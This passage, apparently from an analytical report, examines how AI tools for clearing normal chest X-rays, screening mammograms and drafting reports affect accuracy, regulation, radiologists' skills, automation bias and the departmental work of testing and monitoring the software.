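| Keski-Filppula and colleagues | 9,579 | 1,701 (18%) | 156 | 9 |
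| Plesner and colleagues | 1,529 | 130 (9%) | 10 | 1 |
| AuntMinnie | 82,761 | 9,821 (12%) | 426 | 15 |

The last column defines serious errors differently in each row, as "potentially significant" in Oulu, "critical" in Copenhagen and "clinically significant" in Birmingham, but they were rare in all three. Differences between the patients probably explain most of the variation in how many X-rays the AI cleared. Nearly half of the Oulu X-rays were normal, compared with 28% in Copenhagen, where the patients included hospital inpatients and emergency cases.

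A high sensitivity can mislead when most patients have abnormal X-rays. In the Copenhagen study, 72% did, so although ChestLink flagged 99.1% of the abnormal X-rays, the few it missed made up 10 of the 130 it cleared. The radiologists' own reports identified only 72.3% of the abnormal X-rays and 93.5% of the critical ones, although some of the gap may reflect minor findings that radiologists saw and did not think worth mentioning.

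The AI's error rate depends on what counts as normal. In Oulu, the original reports described an abnormality in 156 of the cleared X-rays. Two radiologists re-read these and judged 147 of the abnormalities insignificant, mostly findings such as healed rib fractures and slight thickening of the lung's lining. That reduced the error rate among cleared X-rays from 9% to 0.5%. Their judgement may well be right for primary care, where doctors mainly want to rule out treatable disease. However, Schalekamp and colleagues object that experts re-read only the X-rays on which the AI and the report disagreed, which biased the result. Nash, Vaz and colleagues (2026), in *Autonomous reporting of ‘normal’ chest X-rays by artificial intelligence*, point out that the profession has no agreed definition of a normal chest X-ray. An X-ray that would worry a doctor if the patient were young and healthy may be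 expected in an elderly patient with chronic lung disease.

The best recent evidence on this kind of clearing concerns a rival product, Annalise CXR Enterprise. *AI Triage of Normal Chest Radiographs* (Storey, Chung and colleagues, 2026) reports a year-long silent trial at five hospital sites of the UK's National Health Service (NHS), in which the software analysed real patients' images as they arrived but did not affect their care. It classified 12,422 of 63,083 X-rays as normal, and experts found 31 clinically significant misses among them. The paper gives the miss rate as 0.05%, which is the share of all the X-rays. The rate among those the software called normal was 0.25%, or one in 400, which is more relevant to a patient whose X-ray no radiologist will open.

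A department cannot assume that another product would do as well. EMJ's *Lung Cancer AI Detection Accuracy Varied Across Models* reports that sensitivity for tumours ranged from 20.8% to 77.8% across the chest X-ray products it compared.

In all of these studies, radiologists still reported every X-ray, so the results show how often the AI would have been wrong, but not what happens to patients or staff when radiologists no longer report every X-ray. Hospitals that adopt ChestLink may also start with a human check. Vestre Viken, a Norwegian hospital trust, first had radiologists review the AI's preliminary reports, and Oxipit quotes the trust's implementation leader describing use without review as a "future goal".

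### Replacing the second reader of a mammogram

Many European screening programmes use double reading, in which two radiologists examine each mammogram. AI can replace one of them, which saves up to half of the readings while one radiologist still looks at every image. Under full replacement, nobody looks at the images the AI clears. The screening trials mostly concern replacing the second reader, though their results are sometimes used to argue for full replacement.

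The most important trial is MASAI, which randomly assigned almost 106,000 Swedish women to AI-supported screening or standard double reading between April 2021 and December 2022. In the AI group, software scored each mammogram for its risk of cancer. One radiologist read those with low or intermediate scores, and two read those with high scores. *Over-detection and over-surveillance in breast screening* reports that about 90% of the mammograms had a single reader. The software also marked suspicious areas for the radiologists, so the trial tested a replacement task and an augmentation task together and cannot show how much each contributed to the results.

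*Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography* reports that the AI group had 44% fewer readings and a higher cancer detection rate, 6.4 per 1,000 women against 5.0. Some of the extra cancers might never have caused harm, so a higher detection rate is not necessarily better. The trial's main outcome was therefore the number of interval cancers, which doctors diagnose after a clear screening result and before the next screening is due. These include tumours that the readers missed and tumours that grew quickly after the screening.

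*Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernstrom and Josefsson, January 2026) reported 1.55 interval cancers per 1,000 women in the AI group and 1.76 in the control group. Sensitivity was 80.5% with AI and 73.8% without. Specificity was 98.5% in both groups, so the extra detection did not bring more false alarms.

Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening* describes a 12% reduction in interval cancers, from 93 to 82. That difference could easily be chance, since the 95% confidence interval runs from 35% fewer interval cancers to 18% more. The researchers had decided in advance to accept the AI if they could rule out a 20% increase, and they narrowly did. MASAI is good evidence that one radiologist with AI misses no more dangerous cancers than two radiologists without it, and weaker evidence that one radiologist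 with AI misses fewer. The AI group also had fewer interval cancers that were large or of an aggressive type, but Gommers and colleagues report this without a statistical test.

The two rates also suggest a smaller benefit than the detection figures imply. Screening found 1.4 more cancers per 1,000 women in the AI group, but only 0.2 fewer per 1,000 appeared in the following two years. Most of the additional cancers would therefore not have surfaced before the next screening. Some were probably dangerous tumours caught early, and others may have been harmless. Telling them apart would require a longer follow-up.

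ScreenTrustCAD, another Swedish study, came closer to testing full replacement. Two radiologists and an AI system each assessed the same mammograms, and the radiologists did not see the AI's results, so the researchers could compare different combinations of readers on the same women. *The Future of Breast Cancer Organized Screening Program Through Artificial Intelligence* reports that one radiologist plus AI found 261 cancers, while two radiologists found 250. AI alone found about 2% fewer than the two radiologists, a difference small enough to meet the study's standard for being no worse. But AI alone would have replaced radiologists only in the initial reading. *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* explains that mammograms the AI scored above a set level went to a consensus conference, where radiologists decided whether to recall the woman.

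Replacing one of the two readers of a mammogram with AI creates more work for whoever settles disagreements between readers. *Multi-vendor evaluation of artificial intelligence as an independent reader for double reading* simulated this replacement on 275,900 past examinations. Human workload fell by 30% to 45%, but the share of mammograms that needed arbitration rose from 3.3% to 12.3%. The remaining radiologists would do less routine reading and settle more disputed cases.

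### What regulators allow

The United States does not appear to have authorised any AI to read radiology images alone. At the 2025 meeting of the Radiological Society of North America, Stanford radiologist Nancy Pham named two autonomous AI products in clinical use, Keen reports in *Automation, not replacement*. LumineticsCore, which has FDA clearance, checks for diabetic eye disease and either refers the patient to a specialist or advises another test in a year. ChestLink has a CE mark, the sign that a product meets European Union requirements, but according to Pham it has no FDA clearance for autonomous use.

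ChestLink's CE mark covers reporting without a radiologist, according to AuntMinnie's *Oxipit secures CE Mark for autonomous imaging AI*. European device rules therefore already permit a fully autonomous product for one narrow task, reporting normal chest X-rays. The permission applies only to that product and its stated purpose. Lunit's software also has a CE mark, but not for identifying normal X-rays, and Schalekamp and colleagues note that it needs human oversight. A hospital therefore could not set a low threshold on any approved detector and stop reading the X-rays that score below it.

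Regulatory approval of the software does not settle whether a hospital may use it autonomously, because other laws govern the hospital. Nash and colleagues explain that UK radiation regulations require a human to sign off each report, which makes autonomous reporting illegal there whatever approval the software has. UK data protection law also lets patients opt out of significant decisions made by automated processing alone, so a hospital would need another way to report those patients' scans. In the EU, the AI Act's disputed requirement for human oversight also raises the question of whether hospitals may use such software autonomously.

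British hospitals have used software to clear normal chest X-rays within these limits. *Real-World Performance of Autonomously Reporting Normal Chest Radiographs in NHS Trusts* (Smith, Naunton Morgan and colleagues, 2023) studied a system at hospitals in Somerset and West Yorkshire. Despite the paper's title, the hospitals used the system for decision support rather than autonomous reporting. The study estimated that it could remove 20% of chest X-rays from the reporting workload.

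### The argument in New York

Mitchell Katz, who heads New York City's public hospital system, NYC Health + Hospitals, said, "We could replace a great deal of radiologists with AI at this moment." He thinks regulation is now the main obstacle. The neuroradiologist Rishi Seth, who quotes Katz in *Replacing radiologists doesn’t remove risk*, summarises health system leaders' case as cost savings and better performance in screening mammography.

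Seth replies that radiologists integrate what they see with a patient's history, symptoms and earlier scans, which today's narrow AI products do not. He adds that radiologists' salaries account for less than 1% of hospital operating costs, so replacing them would save little. His main objection is that vendors disclaim responsibility for diagnoses, and if no radiologist has read the scan, the hospital, the referring doctor and the vendor could each blame the others for a missed cancer.

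Both men have an interest in the outcome. Katz runs hospitals that pay radiologists, and Seth is an executive at Rad AI, which sells software for radiologists. Seth's argument from clinical context is convincing for complicated scans but less so for screening mammograms, where the women usually have no symptoms and the question is always the same. It does apply to chest X-rays. Nash and colleagues give the example of a lifelong smoker with a cough and weight loss, who may need a CT even if the X-ray is normal. An automatic report of "no abnormality" could reassure the family doctor too much.

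The best reason for replacement is a shortage of radiologists to read scans, which the argument about salaries also leaves out. Nash and colleagues cite an estimate that 330,000 X-rays in the United Kingdom have waited more than 30 days for a report. The patients affected could get an AI report today instead of a radiologist's report next month, and avoiding the delay may be worth a small risk of error.

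The mammography trials, though, support a more modest claim than Katz's. In MASAI, at least one radiologist read every examination, so the results cannot show what would happen if none did. Gommers, quoted by AJMC, says the results potentially justify using AI to ease radiologists' workloads and free them for other clinical tasks.

Other radiologists are open to wider automation but worry about its failures. Pham sees the appeal of software that clears normal head CTs, which emergency departments order in large numbers, but warns that "the brain is unforgiving". Tara Retson, a radiologist at the University of California San Diego who spoke at the same meeting, argues that human oversight is essential because "AI fails in ways that we don't expect". Patients seem cautious too. In a survey cited by Nash and colleagues, 80% of respondents supported AI in radiology but only 5% endorsed autonomous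 use.

### Conditions for removing the human

Some ethicists argue that a hospital may remove the radiologist from a task when three conditions hold:

1. The AI is at least as accurate as a human expert at that task.
2. An error would pose little risk to the patient.
3. The gain in well-being from faster, cheaper or more accurate results is large.

They developed these conditions for software that grades lumbar spinal stenosis, a narrowing of the spinal canal, on MRI scans. Stenosis can be disabling but is rarely an emergency. A surgeon will examine both the patient and the scan before operating, and will probably notice if the software has exaggerated the narrowing. The gain is largest where radiologists are so scarce that a scan might otherwise go unread. The group includes one of the software's developers, but the conditions don't depend on that product.

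The case for letting AI clear chest X-rays is weaker than the case for letting it check spines. ChestLink may make no more errors than a radiologist, at least on the Copenhagen figures. But an equal error rate is too weak a test if the AI's misses are more serious than a radiologist's, as Plesner's group found. The hardest condition to meet is that mistakes get caught later, because a false all-clear on a chest X-ray usually ends the checks, while a false alarm about a spine leads to more. Whether the benefit is large enough depends on the hospital. A clinic with a month's backlog has much more to gain than one where a radiologist reports every X-ray the same day.

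A department could reduce the risk of missed findings by letting AI clear X-rays only for low-risk patients, such as young people without symptoms who need an X-ray for a job or a visa. This would save less time, because these X-rays are a small part of the work. The department could also set a stricter threshold for clearing X-rays, which would reduce both the risk of missed findings and the time saved.

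None of the conditions concerns the radiologist's skill. Defenders of automation describe reading such scans as mundane and repetitive, and see the time saved as a benefit to radiologists. This view is reasonable if reading normal scans contributes nothing to reading abnormal ones. If it does contribute, the first condition could become easier to meet over time because the human experts had got worse.

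### What radiologists stop seeing

Clearing changes the case mix, the proportions of normal, easy and difficult examinations that a radiologist sees. In the mammogram example, a radiologist would see 68 normal mammograms per cancer instead of 166. The AI clears the lowest-scoring mammograms first, so the most obviously normal ones disappear. The normal ones that remain look at least slightly suspicious, perhaps because of dense tissue or an old scar.

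How much the mix of normal and abnormal X-rays changes depends heavily on the threshold. In Copenhagen, ChestLink would have left radiologists with 1,399 X-rays, of which 22% were normal, compared with 28% before, a difference they might hardly notice. The Lunit software at its default threshold would have changed their work much more. It cleared 442 of the 479 normal X-rays, so only 37 of the remaining 917, or one in 25, were completely normal. Some of the others had only trivial findings, such as a correctly placed pacemaker.

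Replacing only the second reader has a milder effect. Suppose 10,000 mammograms include 60 with cancer. Two radiologists read each of the 1,000 mammograms that the AI scores highest, which include 45 of the cancers, and one radiologist reads each of the rest. The radiologists would then do 11,000 readings instead of 20,000, and 105 of these would be of mammograms with cancer. They would see about 104 normal mammograms per cancer, compared with 166 under standard double reading and 68 when the AI clears 6,000 alone. They would still see the most clearly normal images, though less often.

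Nash and colleagues are concerned that radiologists who rarely see normal chest X-rays will become less confident in calling an image normal, and that their threshold for calling one abnormal may shift. They call this a problem of calibration. They also expect the remaining work to be more tiring, because a list of difficult X-rays has no easy ones to break it up. They offer no measurements of either effect.

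The direction of the shift is also hard to predict. A radiologist who reads almost only abnormal X-rays may start to mistake harmless shadows for disease and order unnecessary CTs. She might also search more carefully because she expects to find something, and so miss less. If both happened, her sensitivity would rise and her specificity would fall, and a department that counted only missed cancers would conclude that her reading had improved.

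Trainees stand to lose more because they have no earlier experience of normal images. Nash and colleagues note that some radiologists find it harder to confidently call an image normal than to identify disease. Trainees learn to do this partly by seeing how much healthy lungs vary with age, build and depth of breath. In a department where software clears most normal X-rays, they would see healthy lungs mainly in images it had flagged as suspicious.

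## Tasks that AI supports under human oversight

When software clears normal scans, radiologists stop seeing them. In an augmentation task, the radiologist still sees every scan and signs off on the result, but how much she practises her skills depends on when she sees the AI's output and how much of the work the AI has already done.

### Four ways to combine a radiologist with AI

A radiologist's work changes least when she searches the scan and decides what it shows before opening the AI's marks. If a mark points to a spot she passed over, she looks again and keeps or changes her opinion. She still practises everything she did before, and also practises judging the marks, but this takes longer than reading without the AI.

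*Human–AI interaction and collaboration in radiology* (2026), a review article, describes a breast screening programme that added AI after standard double reading. If both radiologists cleared a mammogram but the AI flagged it, an arbitrator reviewed it. This extra step found between 0.7 and 1.6 more cancers per 1,000 women, with very few extra recalls. Reading a scan twice may also help a radiologist in court. AJMC (2026) reports a mock-jury study about a radiologist who missed a brain bleed that AI had flagged. Participants sided with the patient less often after an AI-assisted double read than after a single read.

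A department can instead show the software's marks from the start. The software analyses the scan before anyone opens it, and the radiologist sees outlines around the suspicious areas, sometimes with a score. She judges each mark and is supposed to search the rest of the scan too. This gives her practice at telling real lesions from false ones, but less practice at noticing lesions unprompted.

*Influence of AI Decision Support on Radiologists' Performance and Visual Search* (2025), a Dutch eye-tracking study, found that radiologists detected breast cancer more accurately with AI. Twelve radiologists read 150 mammograms, half of them with cancer, according to Technology Networks' *AI support improves accuracy in breast cancer screening*. With AI, they spent more time looking at suspicious areas and less on the rest of the breast. The researchers call this a more efficient search, which is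 fair as long as the cancer is in one of the areas the AI marked. One of them, Gommers, told AuntMinnie in *AI helps radiologists focus on lesions more than entire breast on mammo* that her group is now testing whether to show the marks immediately or only on request.

Triage software reorders the worklist, but the radiologist still has to detect, measure and interpret. When a scan appears at the top of the list with a bleeding alert, she has a hint about what to look for. *Human–AI interaction and collaboration in radiology* points out that the alert deprives a trainee of the chance to look first without knowing the answer. According to *Reader bias in breast cancer screening related to cancer prevalence*, a list that groups suspicious scans together could also shift a radiologist's threshold for calling a scan abnormal, as having AI clear normal scans might.

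In one hospital deployment that the review cites, triage cut the average wait for a report on CT scans showing a clot in the lungs from 59.9 to 47.6 minutes. However, an urgent scan that the software misses may wait longer than before. Huang, Wittbrodt and colleagues (2025), in *Efficiency and Quality of Generative AI–Assisted Radiograph Reporting*, silently tested a system for flagging unexpected pneumothorax, a collapsed lung, on 97,651 X-rays. Its flags were ready in a median of 24 seconds, while radiologists took a median of 24.5 minutes to notify the clinical team. But it flagged only 24 of the 33 cases it was meant to find.

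Of these tasks, drafting reports takes over the most of the radiologist's work. A model writes a draft from the images before the radiologist opens the scan, and she compares it with the images, corrects it and signs. This gives her practice in checking and editing, but not in composing a report. She still practises searching the images if she looks at them before the draft, which then works like a second reader. If she reads the draft first, it influences her search much as marks on the images do, and also gives her an interpretation.

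### When two readers are better than one

The argument for keeping both a radiologist and an AI is that they make different mistakes, which the review calls diagnostic complementarity. Radiologists miss things because they are tired or distracted, while AI tends to fail because it is unfamiliar with the kind of image or lacks clinical context.

Suppose a radiologist correctly classifies 90 of 100 scans as normal or abnormal. The table pairs her with two hypothetical AI tools, one as accurate as she is and one more accurate.

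| | Equally accurate AI | More accurate AI |
|---|---|---|
| Both right | 83 | 87 |
| Only the radiologist right | 7 | 3 |
| Only the AI right | 7 | 8 |
| Both wrong | 3 | 2 |
| Radiologist alone | 90 | 90 |
| AI alone | 90 | 95 |
| Best possible result together | 97 | 98 |

A radiologist and an AI that each read 90 of 100 scans correctly could together get 97 right, because their errors mostly differ. To do so, the radiologist would have to know when to defer to the AI and when to overrule it. If both failed on the same ten scans, together they would still get only 90 right.

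The radiologist and the equally accurate AI disagree on 14 scans. If she settles seven of them correctly, as she could expect to by tossing a coin, the pair gets 90 right, which is no better than either alone. With the more accurate AI, she has to settle at least nine of 11 disagreements correctly to beat the 95 she would get right by always deferring to it. In general, if the AI is right in *c* of the disagreements, she improves on it only by settling more than *c* correctly. She therefore needs finer judgement to add anything as the AI gets better.

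The table also assumes that the radiologist judges each scan independently of the AI. If the AI's answer changes what she sees, she will misread some scans that the AI got wrong and she would have got right on her own. In a 2024 statement, *Developing, Purchasing, Implementing and Monitoring AI Tools in Radiology*, five radiology societies note that recent studies cast doubt on whether humans and AI catch each other's errors.

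In a study of 360 prostate MRI examinations and 61 readers, which the review describes, AI assistance raised sensitivity from 94.3% to 96.8% and specificity from 46.7% to 50.1%. Because both figures rose, the readers were not simply calling more scans abnormal. However, the comparison was with unaided readers, so it does not show whether readers using the AI did better than the AI would have done alone.

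### The study of 140 radiologists

Early studies disagreed about which radiologists gain most from AI assistance. *The Added Effect of Artificial Intelligence on Physicians’ Performance*, a 2021 systematic review, found some studies in which less experienced physicians benefited most and others in which more experienced ones did.

*Heterogeneity and predictors of the effects of AI assistance on radiologists* (Yu, Moehring and colleagues, 2024) reports the largest test. It analysed how 140 radiologists assessed 15 possible findings on chest X-rays from a pool of 324 patients. Of the radiologists, 107 read 30 cases with AI and 30 different cases without it. The other 33 read 60 cases under four conditions, with and without AI and with and without the patient's history. The radiologists gave each finding a probability from 0 to 100, and the study measured how far each probability was from a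 reference value.

Without AI, radiologists' average errors ranged from about 6 to 14 points. With AI, the change in error ranged from 1.4 points better to 1.3 points worse. For judging whether an X-ray was abnormal at all, it ranged from 5.6 points better to 8.9 worse. After a correction for chance variation, the half of the radiologists who responded best improved by about 0.5 points on average, and the other half got worse by about 0.4. The overall benefit was therefore close to zero, even though AI helped some radiologists and hurt others.

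Yu and colleagues found that years of experience, specialising in chest imaging and previous use of AI tools did not predict which radiologists would benefit from AI. Weaker radiologists did not benefit more either. Measuring skill and benefit on the same X-rays would have made it look as if they did, because someone who does badly on a few cases by bad luck will usually do better on a second attempt, with or without help. This apparent pattern disappeared when the researchers used separate cases for the two measurements. Some earlier claims about novices may be flawed because they relied on the same cases for both.

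The AI's accuracy on each case mattered more. Radiologists' errors fell by 0.7 points on average when the AI's predicted probability was within 20 points of the reference value, but rose by nearly 17 points when it was more than 80 points off. AI errors this large were rare (371 assessments, against 176,130 in the accurate group), but the results suggest that radiologists often could not tell a bad prediction from a good one.

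The software in this study gave only a number for each finding, so radiologists couldn't see which part of the image had produced it. The study's design also prevented the researchers from checking whether radiologists learned to use the AI better over time. Yu and colleagues advise hospitals to test each radiologist with the actual software before deciding who should use it. Later experiments have examined the effects of AI errors more closely.

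### Experiments with wrong suggestions

Automation bias in image reading predates today's AI. *Source-Dependent Deference in Medical Imaging Agents Under Falsified Findings* (2026) cites research on earlier computer-aided detection showing that incorrect prompts from the software made readers miss cancers they had found without it.

In the best-known modern experiment, Dratsch and colleagues (2023) asked 27 radiologists to rate mammograms on BI-RADS, the standard scale of suspicion for breast images. The radiologists saw suggested ratings that they believed came from a new AI product, according to the review article *Augmentation or erosion?*. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. A smaller 2025 experiment, *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, had nine readers look for bulging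 brain arteries on 20 scans, once with AI and once without. Some of the AI's marks were false alarms.

| Readers' experience | Mammograms rated correctly, AI right | Mammograms rated correctly, AI wrong | False-alarm aneurysm scans called normal, no AI | The same scans, with AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 79.7% | 19.8% | 63.3% | 23.3% |
| Moderate | 81.3% | 24.8% | 60.0% | 46.7% |
| High | 82.3% | 45.5% | 63.3% | 63.3% |

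Experience protected readers from wrong suggestions in both experiments, but only partly with mammograms. The fall in the mammogram columns overstates the harm because it compares wrong suggestions with right ones, so part of the difference is the help readers got from the right ones. After the first ten, 30% of the suggestions were also wrong, so the result shows how radiologists respond to wrong advice but gives little indication of how often they will get it in a clinic. The aneurysm experiment did include an unaided comparison, but with only 30 readings in each cell.

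*Automation bias in action* (Taib, Partridge and colleagues, July 2026) tested a commercial AI product with ten readers from the NHS breast screening programme, who had a median of 14 years' experience. They read mammograms unaided, then read them with the AI six weeks later while cameras tracked their eyes. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* reports that the 60 cases included 14 cancers that the AI had missed. The median reader found 71% of these cancers unaided and 39% with the AI.

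These 14 cancers correspond to the row of the earlier table in which only the radiologist is right. A typical reader would find roughly ten of them unaided, but four or five fewer when using the AI, which had not marked them. The same readers did better with the AI on 14 healthy mammograms that it had wrongly marked, where their specificity rose from 21% to 39%. In one example, six of the ten readers marked a false positive unaided, but only two did so when the AI showed marks with low scores. The scores may have reassured them that the suspicious areas were probably harmless.

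Diagnostic Imaging (2026) concludes that a "clean" AI result may be the most dangerous kind. In AuntMinnieEurope's *What should we teach radiology residents now that the algorithm reads too?*, the radiologist Filippo Pesapane attributes this to readers searching less when the AI had marked nothing, as eye-tracking showed. But reduced searching is unlikely to account for the whole 32-point fall, because readers' fixations on the missed cancers fell only from 0.47 to 0.44 per second and became only about 4% shorter. Some readers probably looked at the cancer and dismissed it because the AI had not marked it.

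The study by Taib and colleagues was small, and they call for caution. About a third of its cancers were ones the AI had missed, far more than a screening programme should expect. The unaided reading always came first, so the order could have affected the results. The finding also seems to conflict with that of Yu and colleagues, who found that AI probabilities that were too low did less harm than ones that were too high. However, the studies used different measures, as Yu and colleagues averaged errors in probability across 15 findings and Taib and colleagues counted cancers.

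Wrong advice from a human might do similar damage. *Source-Dependent Deference in Medical Imaging Agents Under Falsified Findings* describes an earlier experiment in which humans wrote all the advice, but researchers labelled some of it as coming from AI. Inaccurate advice made physicians less accurate whichever label it carried. Explanations of AI predictions don't seem to help much. AuntMinnieEurope's *AI imaging bias reduces diagnostic accuracy* reports a randomised study in which systematically biased predictions reduced clinicians' accuracy to 61.7%. Adding explanations raised it only to 63.9%, an improvement that could be due to chance.

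A wrong AI suggestion can also change how a doctor manages a finding she has read correctly. *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, a simulation study from October 2026, gave radiology residents misleading risk estimates for breast images. In 19.4% of the cases where they chose the correct BI-RADS category, they still changed the patient's management to match the AI's mistake, an error that a department would miss if it checked only the categories.

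### Editing a drafted report

Early studies of AI-drafted reports measured the quality of the drafts. *Consensus, dissensus and synergy between clinicians and specialist foundation models* (2023) evaluated Flamingo-CXR, a model that writes chest X-ray reports. On abnormal X-rays in one dataset, experts found 0.12 errors per AI report and 0.15 per original human report. AI and human reports have remained close in quality in later research. *Effectiveness, Safety, and Workflow Burden of Large Language Model–Based Medical Report Generation*, a September 2026 systematic review, cites a large chest X-ray study in which readers accepted 70.5% of AI reports and 73.3% of radiologists' reports, and judged that 18.5% of the AI reports and 17.8% of the human ones had missed something.

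Two sets of reports can have similar error rates but contain different errors, so a radiologist who edits a draft may still improve it. One early pilot, *The Impact of AI Assistance on Radiology Reporting* (2024), tested this by planting one to three errors in half of the drafts for 20 chest CTs. Average reporting time fell from 573 to 435 seconds. With only three readers, the pilot was too small to estimate reliably how many planted errors would remain after editing.

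Huang and colleagues ran the first large test of AI-drafted reports in live care, at a 12-hospital academic system in the United States. A model drafted reports for X-rays of every part of the body within seconds of the scan. The researchers compared 11,980 X-rays that radiologists reported from drafts with 11,980 that the same radiologists had reported earlier without them. Average documentation time fell by 15.5%, from 189 to 160 seconds. The radiologists' colleagues reviewed 800 of the reports without knowing which had begun as drafts, and found no difference in accuracy.

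The radiologists changed, added or deleted a median of 31 words for every 100 in the draft for chest X-rays, and 63 for other X-rays. Some of those edits must have been matters of style, but radiologists who rewrite that much are clearly reading the draft. They later issued corrections to 17 reports from the drafted group and 16 from the other, but this is weaker evidence of safety than it looks, because radiologists issue corrections only for errors that somebody notices. The drafts date from late 2023 and early 2024, when models were weaker and their drafts probably needed more editing than they do now.

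Newer studies report larger benefits. In *NV-Reason-CT* (2026), a study by the developers of a model for CT scans, radiologists' self-reported average time to interpret a scan and write the report fell from 26 to 13 minutes with the AI. They said they had reviewed each case carefully before turning to the AI, and that it found nothing they had missed. If so, they still practised searching for abnormalities, and most of the time they saved was in writing the report.

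AI drafts can also improve reports by less experienced staff. In *A DeepSeek-powered AI system for automated chest radiograph interpretation in clinical practice*, two junior radiologists reported each patient's X-ray, one by editing an AI draft and the other from scratch. Senior radiologists finalised the reports. The edited reports averaged 4.36 for quality, and those written from scratch averaged 4.12. The study measured the reports, so it cannot show whether the junior radiologists who used drafts would write better or worse reports without them.

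### Crowston and Bolici's model

Whether editing maintains a skill or lets it lapse probably depends on what the AI leaves for the human to do. *Deskilling and upskilling with AI systems* (Crowston and Bolici, 2025) breaks the work into steps. The user assesses the task, gives the AI an input, evaluates the output, accepts it, edits it or asks for another, and then completes the task. Each step can require expertise or make it unnecessary.

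In the model, AI may have no effect on the value of expertise. It may instead have a levelling effect, in which a novice with AI performs about as well as an expert, or a multiplier effect, in which experts gain more and the gap widens. Crowston and Bolici expect levelling when the input is fixed and the output is easy to judge and needs little editing, because experts then cannot use their expertise. They expect expertise to keep its value when the output is hard to judge or edit.

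An AI assistant for customer service staff suggested relevant documents, which took little skill to judge. Novices and low-skilled workers became 34% more productive, while experts hardly benefited. By contrast, when another system suggested billing codes for medical records, experienced coders gained more than less experienced ones because they could rule out wrong suggestions faster.

In radiology the scan is usually the input, so the skill lies in evaluating and editing. A radiologist gets plenty of practice at both when a draft needs 63 changes per 100 words. She gets less when she accepts a nodule mark with a click, unless she examines the nodule closely first. The model also implies that practice will decrease as drafts improve, even if the department doesn't change how it works.

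Crowston and Bolici use "deskilling" to mean that a job needs less skill, which can happen without anyone losing a skill. They leave open whether novices who work with AI learn the task or no longer need to.

The model is based on about a dozen studies, none of which studied radiologists, and it does not fit the largest radiology experiment well. Yu and colleagues' software gave each radiologist a probability and nothing to edit, which should have produced levelling according to the model. But the radiologists who were best without AI were generally still the best with it, and skill did not predict who benefited. One possible reason is that, although a probability is easy to read, a radiologist has to read the X-ray to judge whether "70% likely" is right.

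### When signing becomes routine

An augmentation task becomes a replacement task when the radiologist stops checking the AI's output but still signs the report. This can happen without any change in the rules, because reporting software accepts the signature whether the radiologist has searched the scan or only skimmed the draft.

A laboratory study suggests how this might begin. Five radiologists used AI drafts to report 756 chest X-rays in seven batches. According to *Radiologist Interaction with Artificial Intelligence-Generated Preliminary Reports*, reading time fell from 25.8 to 19.3 seconds as they adapted, and the share of drafts they found acceptable rose from 54.6% to 60.2%. Radiology Business' *Radiologists see significant reduction in reading times with AI-generated reports* defines "acceptable" as approved without revision.

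The radiologists may have revised fewer drafts because they got used to the model's style and stopped making cosmetic changes or, more worryingly, because they checked less. Both would look the same in these figures, and the researchers call for studies of how growing confidence affects diagnosis. Even at the end, the radiologists were revising about 40% of the drafts, so they were not approving them automatically.

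The incentives favour less checking, especially when the AI is good. Suppose that 2 in every 100 drafts contain a serious error, and that searching the images properly adds 20 seconds to each report. The radiologist would spend an extra 33 minutes on 100 reports to catch at most two errors. The department notices the 33 minutes every day, but may not hear about a missed error for months, if at all. Crowston and Bolici describe an experiment that found a similar problem among expert recruiters. Those with a less accurate system examined job applications more carefully, and judged them better, than those with a more accurate system who simply followed it.

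EMJ's *AI Speeds Chest X-Ray Reading but Not Accuracy* describes a study in which four of five radiologists reported more confidence with AI and three read significantly faster, but accuracy did not improve. The review of human–AI interaction suggests that experts who at first distrust a tool may come to rely on it too much as they grow familiar with it and lose confidence in their own readings.

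Departments could detect the most obvious cases of poor oversight from data they already have. The system that Huang and colleagues studied logged every draft, every final report and the time taken. A department with such a log could look for reports that a radiologist signed unedited in less time than it takes to view the images. It would need a different time limit for each type of scan, since a wrist X-ray takes less time to view than a chest CT.

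Such a log would not reveal a radiologist who opens every image only to confirm what the draft says. She would spend a plausible amount of time on each case, correct the occasional mistake and pass the test, even if she had not searched a scan without a draft in the past year. Beger and colleagues point out that reviewing AI output is a different activity from reading a scan from scratch.

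## The new work of maintaining AI

A department has to test AI software before using it and keep testing it afterwards, because a log of signing times may show that a radiologist opened the images, but not whether the AI was right about them. This testing takes up some of the time that AI saves, and parts of it need the same skill that the AI has taken over.

Two professional bodies issued detailed advice in 2026. The Royal College of Radiologists (2026) wrote *Post-deployment monitoring and safety reporting of AI medical imaging devices* for NHS departments. The American College of Radiology wrote the *ACR-SIIM Practice Parameter for Imaging Artificial Intelligence (AI)* with the Society for Imaging Informatics in Medicine (SIIM) for American practices. The table combines their advice on who does each maintenance task, and lists a likely person where neither document names one.

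| Maintenance task | Who does it | Main skill |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing a tool | A governance group that includes a radiologist | Judging whether the evidence fits local patients |
| Testing it on local images | Radiologists, with a data scientist and a medical physicist | Reading scans unaided, statistics |
| Setting thresholds | The governance group, with a data scientist and the vendor | Weighing missed disease against false alarms |
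| Training staff | The vendor and experienced users | Knowing where the tool tends to fail |
| Monitoring for drift | Data scientists, physicists and IT staff | Statistics, knowledge of the scanners |
| Auditing samples | Radiologists | Reading scans unaided |
| Investigating incidents | Radiologists, safety staff and the vendor | Reading scans unaided, tracing causes |
| Rechecking after updates | Physicists, data scientists and radiologists | Comparing versions, reading scans unaided |
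| Withdrawing the tool | A named person with the authority to do so | Judging when the risk is too high |

### Choosing, testing and setting up

The American College of Radiology advises a radiologist who requests a tool to stay out of the decision on it, because the governance group's members should be impartial. The group mainly has to judge whether a vendor's results will hold for its own patients. It is sometimes unclear from the vendor's documents which patients the tool is for. The Royal College of Radiologists cites a study in which suitability for children was unclear for 41% of devices.

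The department should agree on a pass mark for local testing before it sees any results. The test images should come from all its types of scanner and include some of poor quality. The software can then run in shadow mode, analysing real patients' scans without showing radiologists its output. The radiologists are still working unaided, so the department can count how many more findings the AI could have helped them catch. If 40 patients had a collapsed lung, and the radiologists missed three that the AI flagged, the AI could have raised detection by up to 7.5 percentage points. *Human–AI interaction and collaboration in radiology* recommends a small pilot after shadow mode, before the whole department gets the tool.

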